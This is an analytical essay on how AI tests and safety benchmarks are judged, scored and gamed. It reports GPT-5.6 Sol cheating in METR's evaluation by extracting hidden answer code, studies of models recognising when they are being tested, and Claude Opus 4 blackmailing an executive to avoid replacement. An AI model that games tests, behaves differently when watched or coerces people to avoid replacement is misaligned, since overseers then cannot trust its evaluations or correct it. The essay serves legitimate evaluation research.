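One way out is *calibration*, which means testing an instrument on a signal of known size. Weber's critics sent electrical pulses into their bars and found that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that this still required a similarity judgement, because someone had to accept that an electrical pulse at one end of a bar was a fair substitute for a wave passing through all of it. Weber weakened his case by accepting the method, while another researcher doubted it and tried to calibrate his detector with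 a small rotating bar instead.

### The argument for studying testers

These cases support an argument with three premises:

1. Anyone who uses a test result to draw a conclusion about the world must judge that the test is similar to the world in the relevant ways.
2. People make that judgement.
3. Their position and interests can affect it.

Fully explaining a test result and how others interpreted it requires studying the people who produced and used it.

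The best supported of these claims is that applying a test result beyond the test requires a similarity judgement. The statement "the model entered nine of 20 simulated networks" is true whatever happens on real networks. But people run such tests to learn about real networks, so they have to judge whether the simulated ones are similar enough. Testing in real conditions also requires this judgement, since next month's users may differ from last month's.

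Software now scores many AI tests, but people still choose the scoring program and decide when to trust it.

The claim is only that position and interests can affect a judgement. MacKenzie's missile specialists and the dispute between the FAA and the pilots are consistent with it, but neither case proves that interests caused the disagreement. Pilots may prefer a faster test because they sit in the aircraft, or because they have better evidence about speed. Researchers therefore have a reason to study the testers, but can't use the argument to predict what they will find.

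### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which a single judgement changed the result more than twentyfold. METR was estimating the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work for two hours without stopping. METR's software tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

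METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It classifies a run as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count such runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
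|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each rule makes a different assumption about what a cheating run shows. Counting the run as a failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, because a model that copies answers is no help when there is no answer to copy. But this rule may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting the run as a success treats finding the shortcut as equal to doing the work. Leaving the run out is less neutral than it seems, because this rule removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

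The result also depends on judgements besides the counting rule. METR had to detect the cheating before it could apply the rule, and it believes the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats. There is also a question of construct validity, which is whether hours of human work are a good measure of ability at all.

METR considers none of the three figures from its own test robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

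Someone studying this result would want to know how METR's staff defined cheating and handled borderline runs. They would also look at METR's relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI supplied the access, and its communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. The lowest of the three figures came from METR's standard method, but METR also published the figures the alternatives would have produced, which counts against the suspicion that it chose a rule to please OpenAI.

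### Three objections

Everybody knows that people design tests, so a study that establishes nothing more can fairly be called trivial. Specific findings are more useful. Readers can't do much with the fact that people made choices in METR's evaluation, but if they know that the result is 11 hours or 270, depending on one counting rule, they can ask which rule fits the decision at hand.

A more serious objection is that the origin of a judgement does not make it false. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking it does the *genetic fallacy*. The pilots' association may have an interest in stricter tests and still be right about bird speeds. The argument avoids the fallacy as long as people use it to explain results, not refute them.

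Even so, a result's origins help to show how much checking it needs. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) notes that the FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers. Delegation does not make an engine unsafe, but it does make an outsider's repeat of the test more valuable, because an outsider is less likely to share the manufacturer's reasons for accepting a doubtful similarity.

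Test results need not be arbitrary, even if human judgement enters every test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes strategies that give scientists good reasons to trust a result, such as checking that an instrument reproduces known effects, looking for the same result with a different kind of instrument, and ruling out other explanations. If several quite different microscopes show the same pattern of dots in a cell, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if all of them had produced it by mistake. None of these strategies guarantees a correct result, but together they leave much less room for choice.

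Critics of Collins argue that such strategies were available in Weber's case too. In *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, Franklin (1999) disputes the idea that physicists were trapped in a circle. They had specific evidence against Weber. For example, he had reported matching signals from his own detector and another group's, but the two records turned out to be about four hours apart. Feiten also identifies a gap in Collins's reasoning, because physicists' reliance on reputation does not show that they had no scientific criteria to use.

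In the book that made the regress famous, Collins wrote that "neither anarchy nor nihilism" follows from recognising that expertise is human, and that scientists are still the people to ask about the natural world. He and Franklin disagree about how far the evidence settled the Weber dispute, and Franklin's examples suggest that it did more to settle it than Collins allowed.

METR's figures are not arbitrary either. Even the lowest of its intervals starts at five hours, so none of the counting rules would support a claim that the model fails most ten-minute tasks.

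### The symmetry principle

Sociologists who study disputed results try to follow the *symmetry principle*, which David Bloor, a founder of the sociology of scientific knowledge, set out in 1976: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs" (quoted in the course notes *SOCI 325*). A historian who follows it would examine the ambitions, training and evidence of both Weber and his critics, rather than explain Weber's claim by his ambition and his critics' view by the facts.

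A symmetrical account applies the same types of cause to both groups, but the specific causes can differ. One group may have had better instruments, and the account can include this as long as the analyst also examines the other group's instruments.

Collins defends the principle as a working method. If researchers are free to explain a belief by saying it was true, they will stop asking how scientists came to hold it. He admits that following the principle takes discipline. When detectors picked up a signal in September 2015, he was convinced within days that it was a real gravitational wave. As a sociologist, he still had to explain, without appealing to the wave, why physicists accepted this detection after rejecting about half a dozen others since Weber's.

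In AI testing, symmetry is most useful when two evaluations disagree. Suppose a developer tests a model and concludes that it is safe, while a campaign group tests it and concludes that it is unsafe. A researcher applying symmetry would examine who funded both tests, who chose the tasks and what each side stood to gain, instead of explaining the developer's result by money and the campaign group's by the facts.

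In *Context and Symmetry in Auditing*, Harvey, Moss and colleagues (2026) apply the principle of symmetry to cases in which nobody knows the right answer. They examined a motion-capture system, which infers the position of a person's bones from sensors. An auditor might check its estimate of forearm length with a tape measure, but the tape follows the surface of the body rather than the bone, so it may also be wrong. Harvey, Moss and colleagues therefore treat both measurements as provisionally true and investigate where they conflict. In their view, symmetry prevents auditors from assuming that the older method must be correct, without erasing the difference between truth and error.

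Symmetry is a rule for explaining how people came to accept a test result. Anyone who must act on the result, such as a regulator deciding whether to approve a model, still has to weigh the evidence.

### Subjects that behave differently when tested

A rocket seal behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. When the subject can detect the test, it may behave differently, which makes it much harder to predict from the results how it will behave outside the test.

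Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. In the official US emissions test, a driver runs the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. Researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions on ordinary roads, and reported their results in 2014. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official test.

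Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions during the road measurements explained the difference. Regulators then had to establish which test to believe, which is a version of the experimenter's regress. The dispute ended in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of the next year's models. The company admitted that its software recognised the official test and turned on the full emissions controls only during that test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

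Regulators had fixed the sequence of speeds so that they could compare cars fairly, but this made the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's engineers took advantage of this and targeted the measurement itself, an extreme case of what economists call Goodhart's law. The FAA's repeatable bird tests involve the same trade-off, although an engine cannot take advantage of it.

*Evaluation awareness* is AI researchers' term for a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Unlike in the Volkswagen case, nobody needs to have programmed this ability. A model trained on large amounts of text may learn what tests look like, just as it learns what recipes look like.

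Needham and colleagues measured the ability directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect discrimination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that can answer this question when asked may not consider it at other times, or act on the answer.

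Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports how Claude Opus 4 behaved in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers told the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. The difference is large, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed. Its written reasoning also may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

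A later experiment came closer to establishing a cause. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion of being tested in about 13 percent of the conversations in one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with that suspicion, harmful behaviour increased in some cases. The 13 percent figure counts only suspicions the model put into words, so it could understate how often the model recognised a test.

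All these figures describe 2025 models in particular test settings, not AI models in general. For GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR reports "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment, but gives no rate.

Evaluation awareness also changes what a good result means. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR says it might worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could mean that the model is safer or that it is better at recognising tests. METR adds that testers cannot tell which is true from an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

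### Tests that change their surroundings

Projection also assumes that the world will stay much the same while the test is under way. Marres and Stark argue that this is increasingly untrue, because tests used to take place within social settings and are now designed to alter them. Earlier sociologists looked for social influences inside the test, such as the conventions that missile specialists shared, but Marres and Stark want to study how tests affect the society around them.

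Their longest example is atmospheric nuclear weapons testing. The tests measured bombs, but their fallout reached the grass that cows ate and got into milk. Scientists and residents in St. Louis responded with their own test, collecting children's baby teeth. Teeth from children born in 1954 contained four times as much radioactive strontium as teeth from children born in 1951. The survey helped build support for the 1963 treaty that banned atmospheric tests.

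This example dates from the 1950s and nobody intended the fallout, so it supports Marres and Stark's claim about a new era less well than their claim that one test provokes others. Their more recent cases fit the claim about a new era better. For instance, trials of self-driving cars on public streets test both the engineering and the public's response. They offer these cases to prompt thought and do not measure how common such tests have become.

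When a developer releases a chatbot to a small share of the public as a trial, some users learn to trust it and others learn to trick it. Teachers may change the homework they set. By the time the developer releases the chatbot to everyone, the trial has already changed some of the people and institutions whose behaviour it was supposed to predict.

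## Deciding what counts as safe and measuring it

The people who run a public trial of a chatbot also have to decide what to record. No instrument measures safety directly, so someone has to define "safe," choose observable signs of it, and turn those signs into a number. Social scientists have done this for decades with ideas such as democracy and social class, and some AI researchers want to borrow their methods.

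### From an idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. Most of the team work at Microsoft Research. The scheme has four steps:

- *Background concept*: everything that people might mean by a word such as "harmful".
- *Defined concept*: one explicit definition, together with the observable signs that go with it.
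- *Instrument*: the procedures and materials for measuring those signs, such as instructions for raters, a scoring program and a rule for adding up the results.
- *Score*: the number that someone gets by applying the instrument.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives an example from American health care of a mismatch between the definition and the instrument. Software selected patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. The programmes were meant for the people who needed the most care, but the software predicted who would cost the most. Patients with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are, so even perfect cost predictions could have selected the wrong people. In one such model, only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black, and Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not in similar health.

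Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, came with only a broad definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype. That is a question about values, and the workers may not have known that they were settling it.

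A written definition lets more people help decide what counts as safe. Teenagers, parents and psychiatrists can discuss what makes advice harmful, but few of them can critique scoring code. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about fairness, arguing that researchers who seem to disagree about formulas often disagree about what fairness is, and that the people affected cannot easily join a mathematical debate.

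### Harmful advice, step by step

As a demonstration, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a small benchmark of how chatbots reply to American teenagers with mental health problems. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, they explain their choices in enough detail for a reader to trace them through the four steps.

The background concept is very broad. Harmful advice could mean encouraging self-harm, giving the wrong dose of a medicine, or answering so coldly that a teenager stops looking for help. People also disagree about whether refusals are safe. A company lawyer might consider "I can't discuss this" the safest reply, while a psychiatrist might see it as turning away a patient.

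To define harm, Yu and colleagues used an existing scale for judging therapists who treat young people. It covers five skills, including building trust and responding to what the young person says. They counted a chatbot's reply as inadequate if it fell below the scale's "Good" level, which is a demanding standard. An evaluator who compared the chatbot with what the teenager would otherwise have had, perhaps a web search or no help at all, would have defined harm differently.

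In some test conversations the teenager described the problem openly, and in others the teenager hinted at it, put it into a role-play or revealed it gradually. A language model graded every reply. To set how much worse some situations were than others, Yu and colleagues took a clinical scale that runs from 0 to 3 and, with the help of expert judgement, converted its levels into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A poor reply at the top level therefore counts ten times as much as an equally poor reply at level 1, a ratio that experts can give reasons for but that no experiment could discover.

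The results for one category, suicide attempts that led to injury, also depend heavily on whether they account for how many teenagers use each chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below "Good" in 12.5 percent of cases. When Yu and colleagues accounted for teenage use, with estimated shares of 59 percent for ChatGPT and 3 percent for Claude, the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5.

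Whether the two models are equally safe depends on whether safety describes a single conversation or a product's total effect on a population. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure for a single conversation, while a health ministry would want the population figure. The population figure is much less certain because it rests on an assumed number of conversations per month, and Yu and colleagues stress that it is not a count of teenagers who came to harm.

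### Validity, reliability and projection

Jacobs and Wallach describe *construct validity*, or how well a measure captures its concept, as something researchers argue for with several kinds of evidence rather than a formality.

*Content validity* means that a measure covers all of the concept it is meant to measure and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. A benchmark of harmful advice would also leave out part of its concept if all its questions were about medicines.

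*Convergent validity* means that a measure agrees with other sound measures of the same concept. Sarah Wysocki, an American schoolteacher, received a low score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness, although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents thought highly of her. The disagreement was a reason to doubt the model. Agreement is less informative if two measures share a fault. Two risk scores based on arrests will probably agree, and so might two AI benchmarks that use the same language model as a grader.

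An instrument has *predictive validity* if its scores predict something that is related to the concept but was not part of the instrument. The health care software lacked it, because its cost predictions were a poor guide to how ill Black and white patients were. For a benchmark of harmful advice, a researcher could check whether chatbots with worse scores also drew more complaints from users and their families.

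Another kind of evidence that Wallach and colleagues list is *discriminant validity*, which means that a score does not vary with something it should be independent of. Some mathematics benchmarks fall short on this because their scores vary with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. Critics have raised a related worry about safety scores that track general capability. Wallach and colleagues also include the consequences of measuring. For example, a developer who uses a measure of demeaning text to block such text may also block people from the demeaned groups who want help writing about their own lives.

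A measure is *reliable* if it gives the same result when someone repeats it and nothing relevant has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was probably unreliable. But a reliable measure can still be invalid. A program that marks every refusal as safe will produce the same result each time, but it will also mark a chatbot's response as safe when the chatbot refuses to talk to a teenager who has described a plan for suicide.

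Projection is a different step, in which evaluators use test results to infer how a system behaves outside the test. A benchmark may measure harmful advice well in single typed questions but still be a poor guide to conversations that last for weeks. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot behaved last week can grade a random sample of that week's real conversations, which requires little projection. But the score still has a validity problem if the grader counts every refusal as safe.

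Deciding what counts as safe is harder to separate from measuring it when the concept refers to behaviour in the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and have it choose a response. In one example, the model is a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe, and the right answer is obvious. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it act, would have to notice a danger among emails, files and chat messages without being given a list of options.

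According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, such tests assume that a model's written answers indicate how agents built on it behave, and that behaviour in some situations indicates behaviour in others. Both assumptions extrapolate from what was tested, and they become a problem of construct validity because people interpret the scores as measures of general safety. The objection doesn't apply to someone who claims only that the test shows how well a model predicts human moral judgements. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence against the first assumption preliminary and accept that the question is still open.

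### Two raters and 100 replies

Many safety benchmarks depend on human labels, so developers check *inter-rater reliability*, the degree to which different people give the same item the same label. For example, two raters might each label the same 100 chatbot replies as harmful or safe, and the developers would then compare their labels.

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
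| **First rater: harmful** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **First rater: safe** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two raters agreed on 20 harmful replies and 60 safe ones out of 100, so the observed agreement is 0.80. But raters labelling at random would also agree some of the time. Each rater marked 30 percent of the replies as harmful. At random, both would choose "harmful" for 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the replies and "safe" for 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58.

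*Cohen's kappa* is a standard measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. These raters scored about halfway between the two, which is less impressive than "80 percent agreement" sounds.

The correction matters most when harm is rare. Suppose the raters had agreed on only two harmful replies and 78 safe ones, and had again split ten and ten on the rest. They would still agree 80 percent of the time, but mostly because both rated almost everything safe. Chance agreement would be about 0.79 and kappa about 0.05.

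In the original example, the developer now has 20 disputed replies. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution of setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline cases. If the developer drops the 20 disputed replies, the raters agree on all 80 that remain and kappa rises to 1, even though neither rater has become better at recognising harm.

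Dropping the 20 disputed replies shrinks the benchmark by a fifth, but it also removes half of the 40 replies that at least one rater considered harmful. If all 100 original replies came from one chatbot, its rate of harmful advice would be 20 percent when both raters must agree, 40 percent when one rater is enough, and 25 percent after the developer drops the disputed replies. If the developer also removes the questions that led to those replies, a later model could answer all 20 badly without affecting its score.

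Disputed cases are unlikely to be random. In the teenage mental health benchmark, Yu and colleagues compared the language model's grades with an expert's on 30 replies and found that they matched exactly on 77 percent. The grades differed mainly where the expert had inferred a meaning that nobody in the conversation had stated openly. A developer who dropped such cases would be left mostly with conversations in which teenagers say exactly what is wrong.

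A benchmark can have other weaknesses even when its scores closely match human labels. AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, uses a language model to score replies. Its developers compared those scores with human labels and reported a kappa of 0.86. Yu and colleagues checked the benchmark against their own 37-item checklist and found that it fully met seven items, partly met 15 and did not meet 15. For example, it measures a model's refusals in single exchanges and does not cover manipulation that builds up over a conversation.

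### Disagreement as error or as pluralism

Li and colleagues found that benchmark developers disagree about how to interpret disputed labels. They interviewed five people, four listed as working in industry and one in academia, for about an hour each between November 2025 and January 2026. Three of the researchers coded the transcripts and developed themes from them.

Some of the developers treated disagreement as a defect to reduce. One, who had built a mental health benchmark, said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. He organised group discussions and several rounds of labelling to narrow their differences. Another said reliability was necessary for validity, though not sufficient. If the same reply can be labelled harmful or safe depending on who rates it, a change in a model's score may only reflect a change of raters.

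The best argument for this view is that people also disagree about things that have a correct answer. The same developer had found serious reliability problems in well-known image benchmarks, where anyone can check a label by looking at the picture. Raters get tired, misread instructions and lack expertise. If one rater approves a dangerous dose of paracetamol and another does not, the first rater is wrong, and a benchmark that kept both labels would contain an error.

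Others saw disagreement as information about a contested concept. A developer who works on pluralism pointed out that people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes in mind, and she wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views. Disagreement often follows a pattern, which supports this view. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which men rated the same chatbot replies as less toxic than women did. Careless mistakes would not normally divide raters by gender. If a developer settles such cases by majority vote, the group most exposed to a harm may be outvoted on whether it counts as a harm.

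Training raters until they agree does not answer this objection, because kappa rises whether the training cleared up a confusing instruction or taught everyone to apply one person's opinion.

Before deciding what to do with disputed cases, developers can have the same raters label them again some weeks later, collect written reasons, and compare labels across groups. If raters contradict their own earlier labels, or agree once someone explains the medical facts, the disagreement was probably due to error. If they stick to their labels, give coherent reasons, and differ by experience or culture, it probably reflects a real difference in values. A single benchmark is likely to contain both kinds of disagreement.

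Johnson argues that evaluators should report distributions rather than single verdicts. In the example with 100 replies, the developer would publish the 20 split labels alongside the 80 agreed ones. This preserves the disagreement, but whoever approves or rejects the chatbot must still decide how much a split label counts. The person who uses the result then makes the value judgement instead of the benchmark's developer, which is an improvement if that person is more accountable to the public.

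Li and colleagues' study shows that some developers hold each view and what reasons they give, but not how common either view is. The researchers recruited most of the five participants through their own professional networks and social media, and they warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent. Only one participant regularly updated a published benchmark, and participants often did not know whether anyone was using theirs. Participants also did not rely on published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. These findings are also worth checking in larger samples.

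### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

For their main study, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched major AI conferences and a preprint archive for papers that contained the word "benchmark" along with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", and checked by hand that each paper introduced a relevant benchmark. After they had coded 160, further batches added no new patterns, but they continued to 210 to make sure.

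| Finding | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only known risks, with tests fixed in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Report mainly or only a pass–fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
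| Distinguish levels of severity and justify them | 14 | 7% |

Content validity is much easier to judge for the third of the benchmarks that name their omissions, because readers don't have to work out what is missing. Judging by the figures for severity, a typical benchmark counts a mildly rude reply and a dangerous one as one failure each.

Pass–fail rates also don't account for how often people make each kind of request. On the AIR 2024 benchmark, Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Haiku refused about 81 percent of prompts for sexual content and 85 percent of prompts about violence and extremism, but requests for sexual content were more than seven times as common in a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of prompts the model did not refuse in each category by how common such requests were. They estimated that the model would comply with a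 sexual request in about 1.2 percent of all queries and with a violent or extremist one in about 0.1 percent. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, and Yu and colleagues caution that the conversations are not a representative sample.

Their percentages need the same scrutiny. Two team members coded ten benchmarks as a trial and discussed their differences. The whole team then divided up the work, checked one another's coding and settled disagreements by discussion. They recommend that benchmark developers report kappa, but don't report it in the account of their own coding. They describe the exact counts as indicative trends.

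Stopping when no new patterns appear is a sensible way to collect the *kinds* of problem that exist, but a weaker way to estimate how common each one is, because the 210 benchmarks are not a random sample. The review also gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as one that every large developer uses. The largest differences, such as 170 benchmarks for known risks against two that could reveal entirely unforeseen behaviour, would probably still appear in a better sample, but the difference between 34 and 38 percent might not.

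Yu and colleagues found that 198 of the benchmarks, or 94 percent, acknowledged some uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. They counted several kinds, including uncertainty about unstable models and about the choice of test data. Li and colleagues cite the same 94 percent as benchmarks that disclosed uncertainty about their labels, which is a narrower claim. Because the figure covers more than labels, it doesn't show how many developers had trouble with disputed labels, or how many dropped them.

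### "General" benchmarks and the case for imperfect ones

Complaints about construct validity in AI predate today's chatbots. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) objected to researchers treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI, and record scores as signs of progress towards it. They argued that the benchmarks could not support such a broad interpretation. A dataset always has particular contents, chosen by particular people, so it cannot cover a concept with no limits.

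The same habit appears in safety testing. The babysitter question comes from TrustLLM, a set of tests that its developers called a comprehensive study of trustworthiness. "Safe" is nearly as open-ended as "general", and a benchmark with either word in its name can lead readers to conclude more than its questions support.

Defenders of benchmarks reply that a flawed test can still support a comparison, as the bird tests do for jet engines. The history of the word supports them, since a bench mark was originally a groove that surveyors used as a reference point for heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

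Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, reviewed about 100 publications and found recurring problems with benchmarks, including weak construct validity. They selected publications that mainly criticised benchmarks, so their review cannot show how often benchmarks work well. Their definition of a benchmark, based on Raji and colleagues' work, still includes its role as a shared framework for comparing models.

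The defence fails when an error affects some of the things compared more than others. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites which found that men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Anyone who used the profiles to compare the sexes would overestimate the difference in height. In AI testing, a scoring program that tends to misclassify long replies as harmful would make a model that writes long replies look less safe than it is, and the ranking could be wrong even though every model answered the same questions.

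Wallach and colleagues argue that current evaluations are no longer good enough because people use AI systems in so many real settings, though they often hear the defense that these evaluations "kind of work and everyone uses them". They say a clearer measurement process would make it easier to see which scores are comparable. They admit that getting AI researchers to adopt their scheme would take a lot of work, and they do not promise that better measurement will lead to better systems.

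The defence is strongest for rankings and weakest for pass marks. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot could apply any of the three counting rules to both and would often reach the same conclusion about which was safer. A regulator who allowed at most 30 percent harmful replies would need the rate itself, which depends on the rule. The same 100 replies, judged by the same two raters, give a rate of 20, 25 or 40 percent, so the chatbot would pass under two of the rules and fail under the third.

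## How scores change the behaviour of those they measure

Once the chatbot's developer knows which counting rule the regulator uses, it could improve the chatbot's worst replies, train the chatbot to refuse more questions if raters count refusals as safe, or lobby for a different rule. *Reactivity* is a change in the behaviour of people or organisations because someone is measuring them. All three responses are examples of it, whether or not they make anyone safer.

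### Law schools and their rankings

The best-known study of reactivity is about American law schools. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, draws on interviews with deans and other staff about the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking, which used figures such as entrants' test scores and graduates' employment. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out of its test-score figures at the time, and some gave their own graduates temporary jobs so they would count as employed.

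Espeland and Sauder also described a self-fulfilling effect. Applicants respond to small differences in rank that may be meaningless, so the school that happens to rank higher attracts stronger students, and by the next year it really is ahead. The same could happen in AI if a lucky top score brings a developer the money and staff to build a better model. A score can therefore become more accurate because people believed it. Interviews are good evidence of how administrators reasoned, but they do not show how much the average school changed.

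### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and contamination

*Goodhart's law* describes what happens to the measure itself, rather than to people's behaviour as reactivity does. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually quote a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

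*Campbell's law* also covers damage to the activity being measured. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others are tempted to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. If a school spends the spring on practice papers, its exam results become a poorer guide to what pupils know, as Goodhart would expect, but the pupils also miss a spring of ordinary lessons, which was Campbell's concern.

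*Data contamination* means that a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. It can raise a score without anyone having reacted to the benchmark, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, some of which contains benchmarks. It becomes a form of reactivity if a developer seeks out the answers, or leaves them in because it wants the higher score.

### How a score loses its meaning

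Scores usually start to change developers' behaviour by attracting money and attention. Funders look at scores when deciding which developers to back, and Dave and colleagues point out that this makes a high benchmark score more valuable. Developers then learn what raises the score, partly by trial and error and partly from the evaluators. LMArena (2025), which runs a popular public ranking of chatbots, states in its policy that it shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve. Developers move staff and computing time to whatever raises the score, which makes it a weaker guide to quality.

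None of this requires cheating. Suppose users care equally about a model's code and its explanations, but a benchmark tests only the code. A developer has ten engineers, each of whom adds one point a year to the skill they work on. With five engineers on each skill, the benchmark score and the model's overall quality (the average of the two skills) both rise by five points a year.

The developer then moves four engineers from explanations to code. The score rises by nine points a year, but quality still rises by (9 + 1) / 2 = 5. Users are no worse off, yet anyone who judges by the benchmark will think progress has nearly doubled. Users will be worse off if each extra engineer on the same skill adds less than the one before, which is likely.

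According to Dave and colleagues, this gap arises when the benchmark emphasises different things from those users need and developers discover that working towards the benchmark raises their scores faster than working for users does. If the benchmark gave code and explanations equal weight, this developer would have no reason to move anyone.

### Benchmarking as a competition

Research communities chose to turn benchmarks into contests. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) traces this change through three episodes. In the 1960s, researchers began sharing a collection of handwritten characters, which gave them a common problem. In the 1980s, the US government's common task programmes made scores on shared data an official sign of progress. Orr and Kang credit the third episode, the Netflix Prize, with making competition a goal of benchmarking in machine learning.

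Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered $1 million in 2006 to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software. A team won in 2009 by combining a very large number of methods. Netflix had already adopted two methods from an earlier round, but it never used the full winning system because it judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then it was also moving to streaming, where it could learn from what people actually watched. Contestants had improved their scores on the measure Netflix chose, but after a certain point better scores were no longer what Netflix needed.

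### Concentration on a few datasets

If scores influence what researchers work on, researchers should concentrate on the tests that bring the most recognition. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) looked for this pattern in Papers With Code, an online catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers in 133 research areas, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

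Koch and colleagues measured the concentration of dataset use in each research area with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers in an area use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. In an area with five datasets, where the most popular accounts for 60% of uses and the others for 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the coefficient is about 0.63 after a correction for small samples. The median area had reached 0.60 by 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each area, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, although the rise was smaller in language research.

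Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Researchers often borrowed datasets from other areas, even where their own area had produced plenty. Only about 7.5 percent of papers on image generation tested their systems on data made for that purpose.

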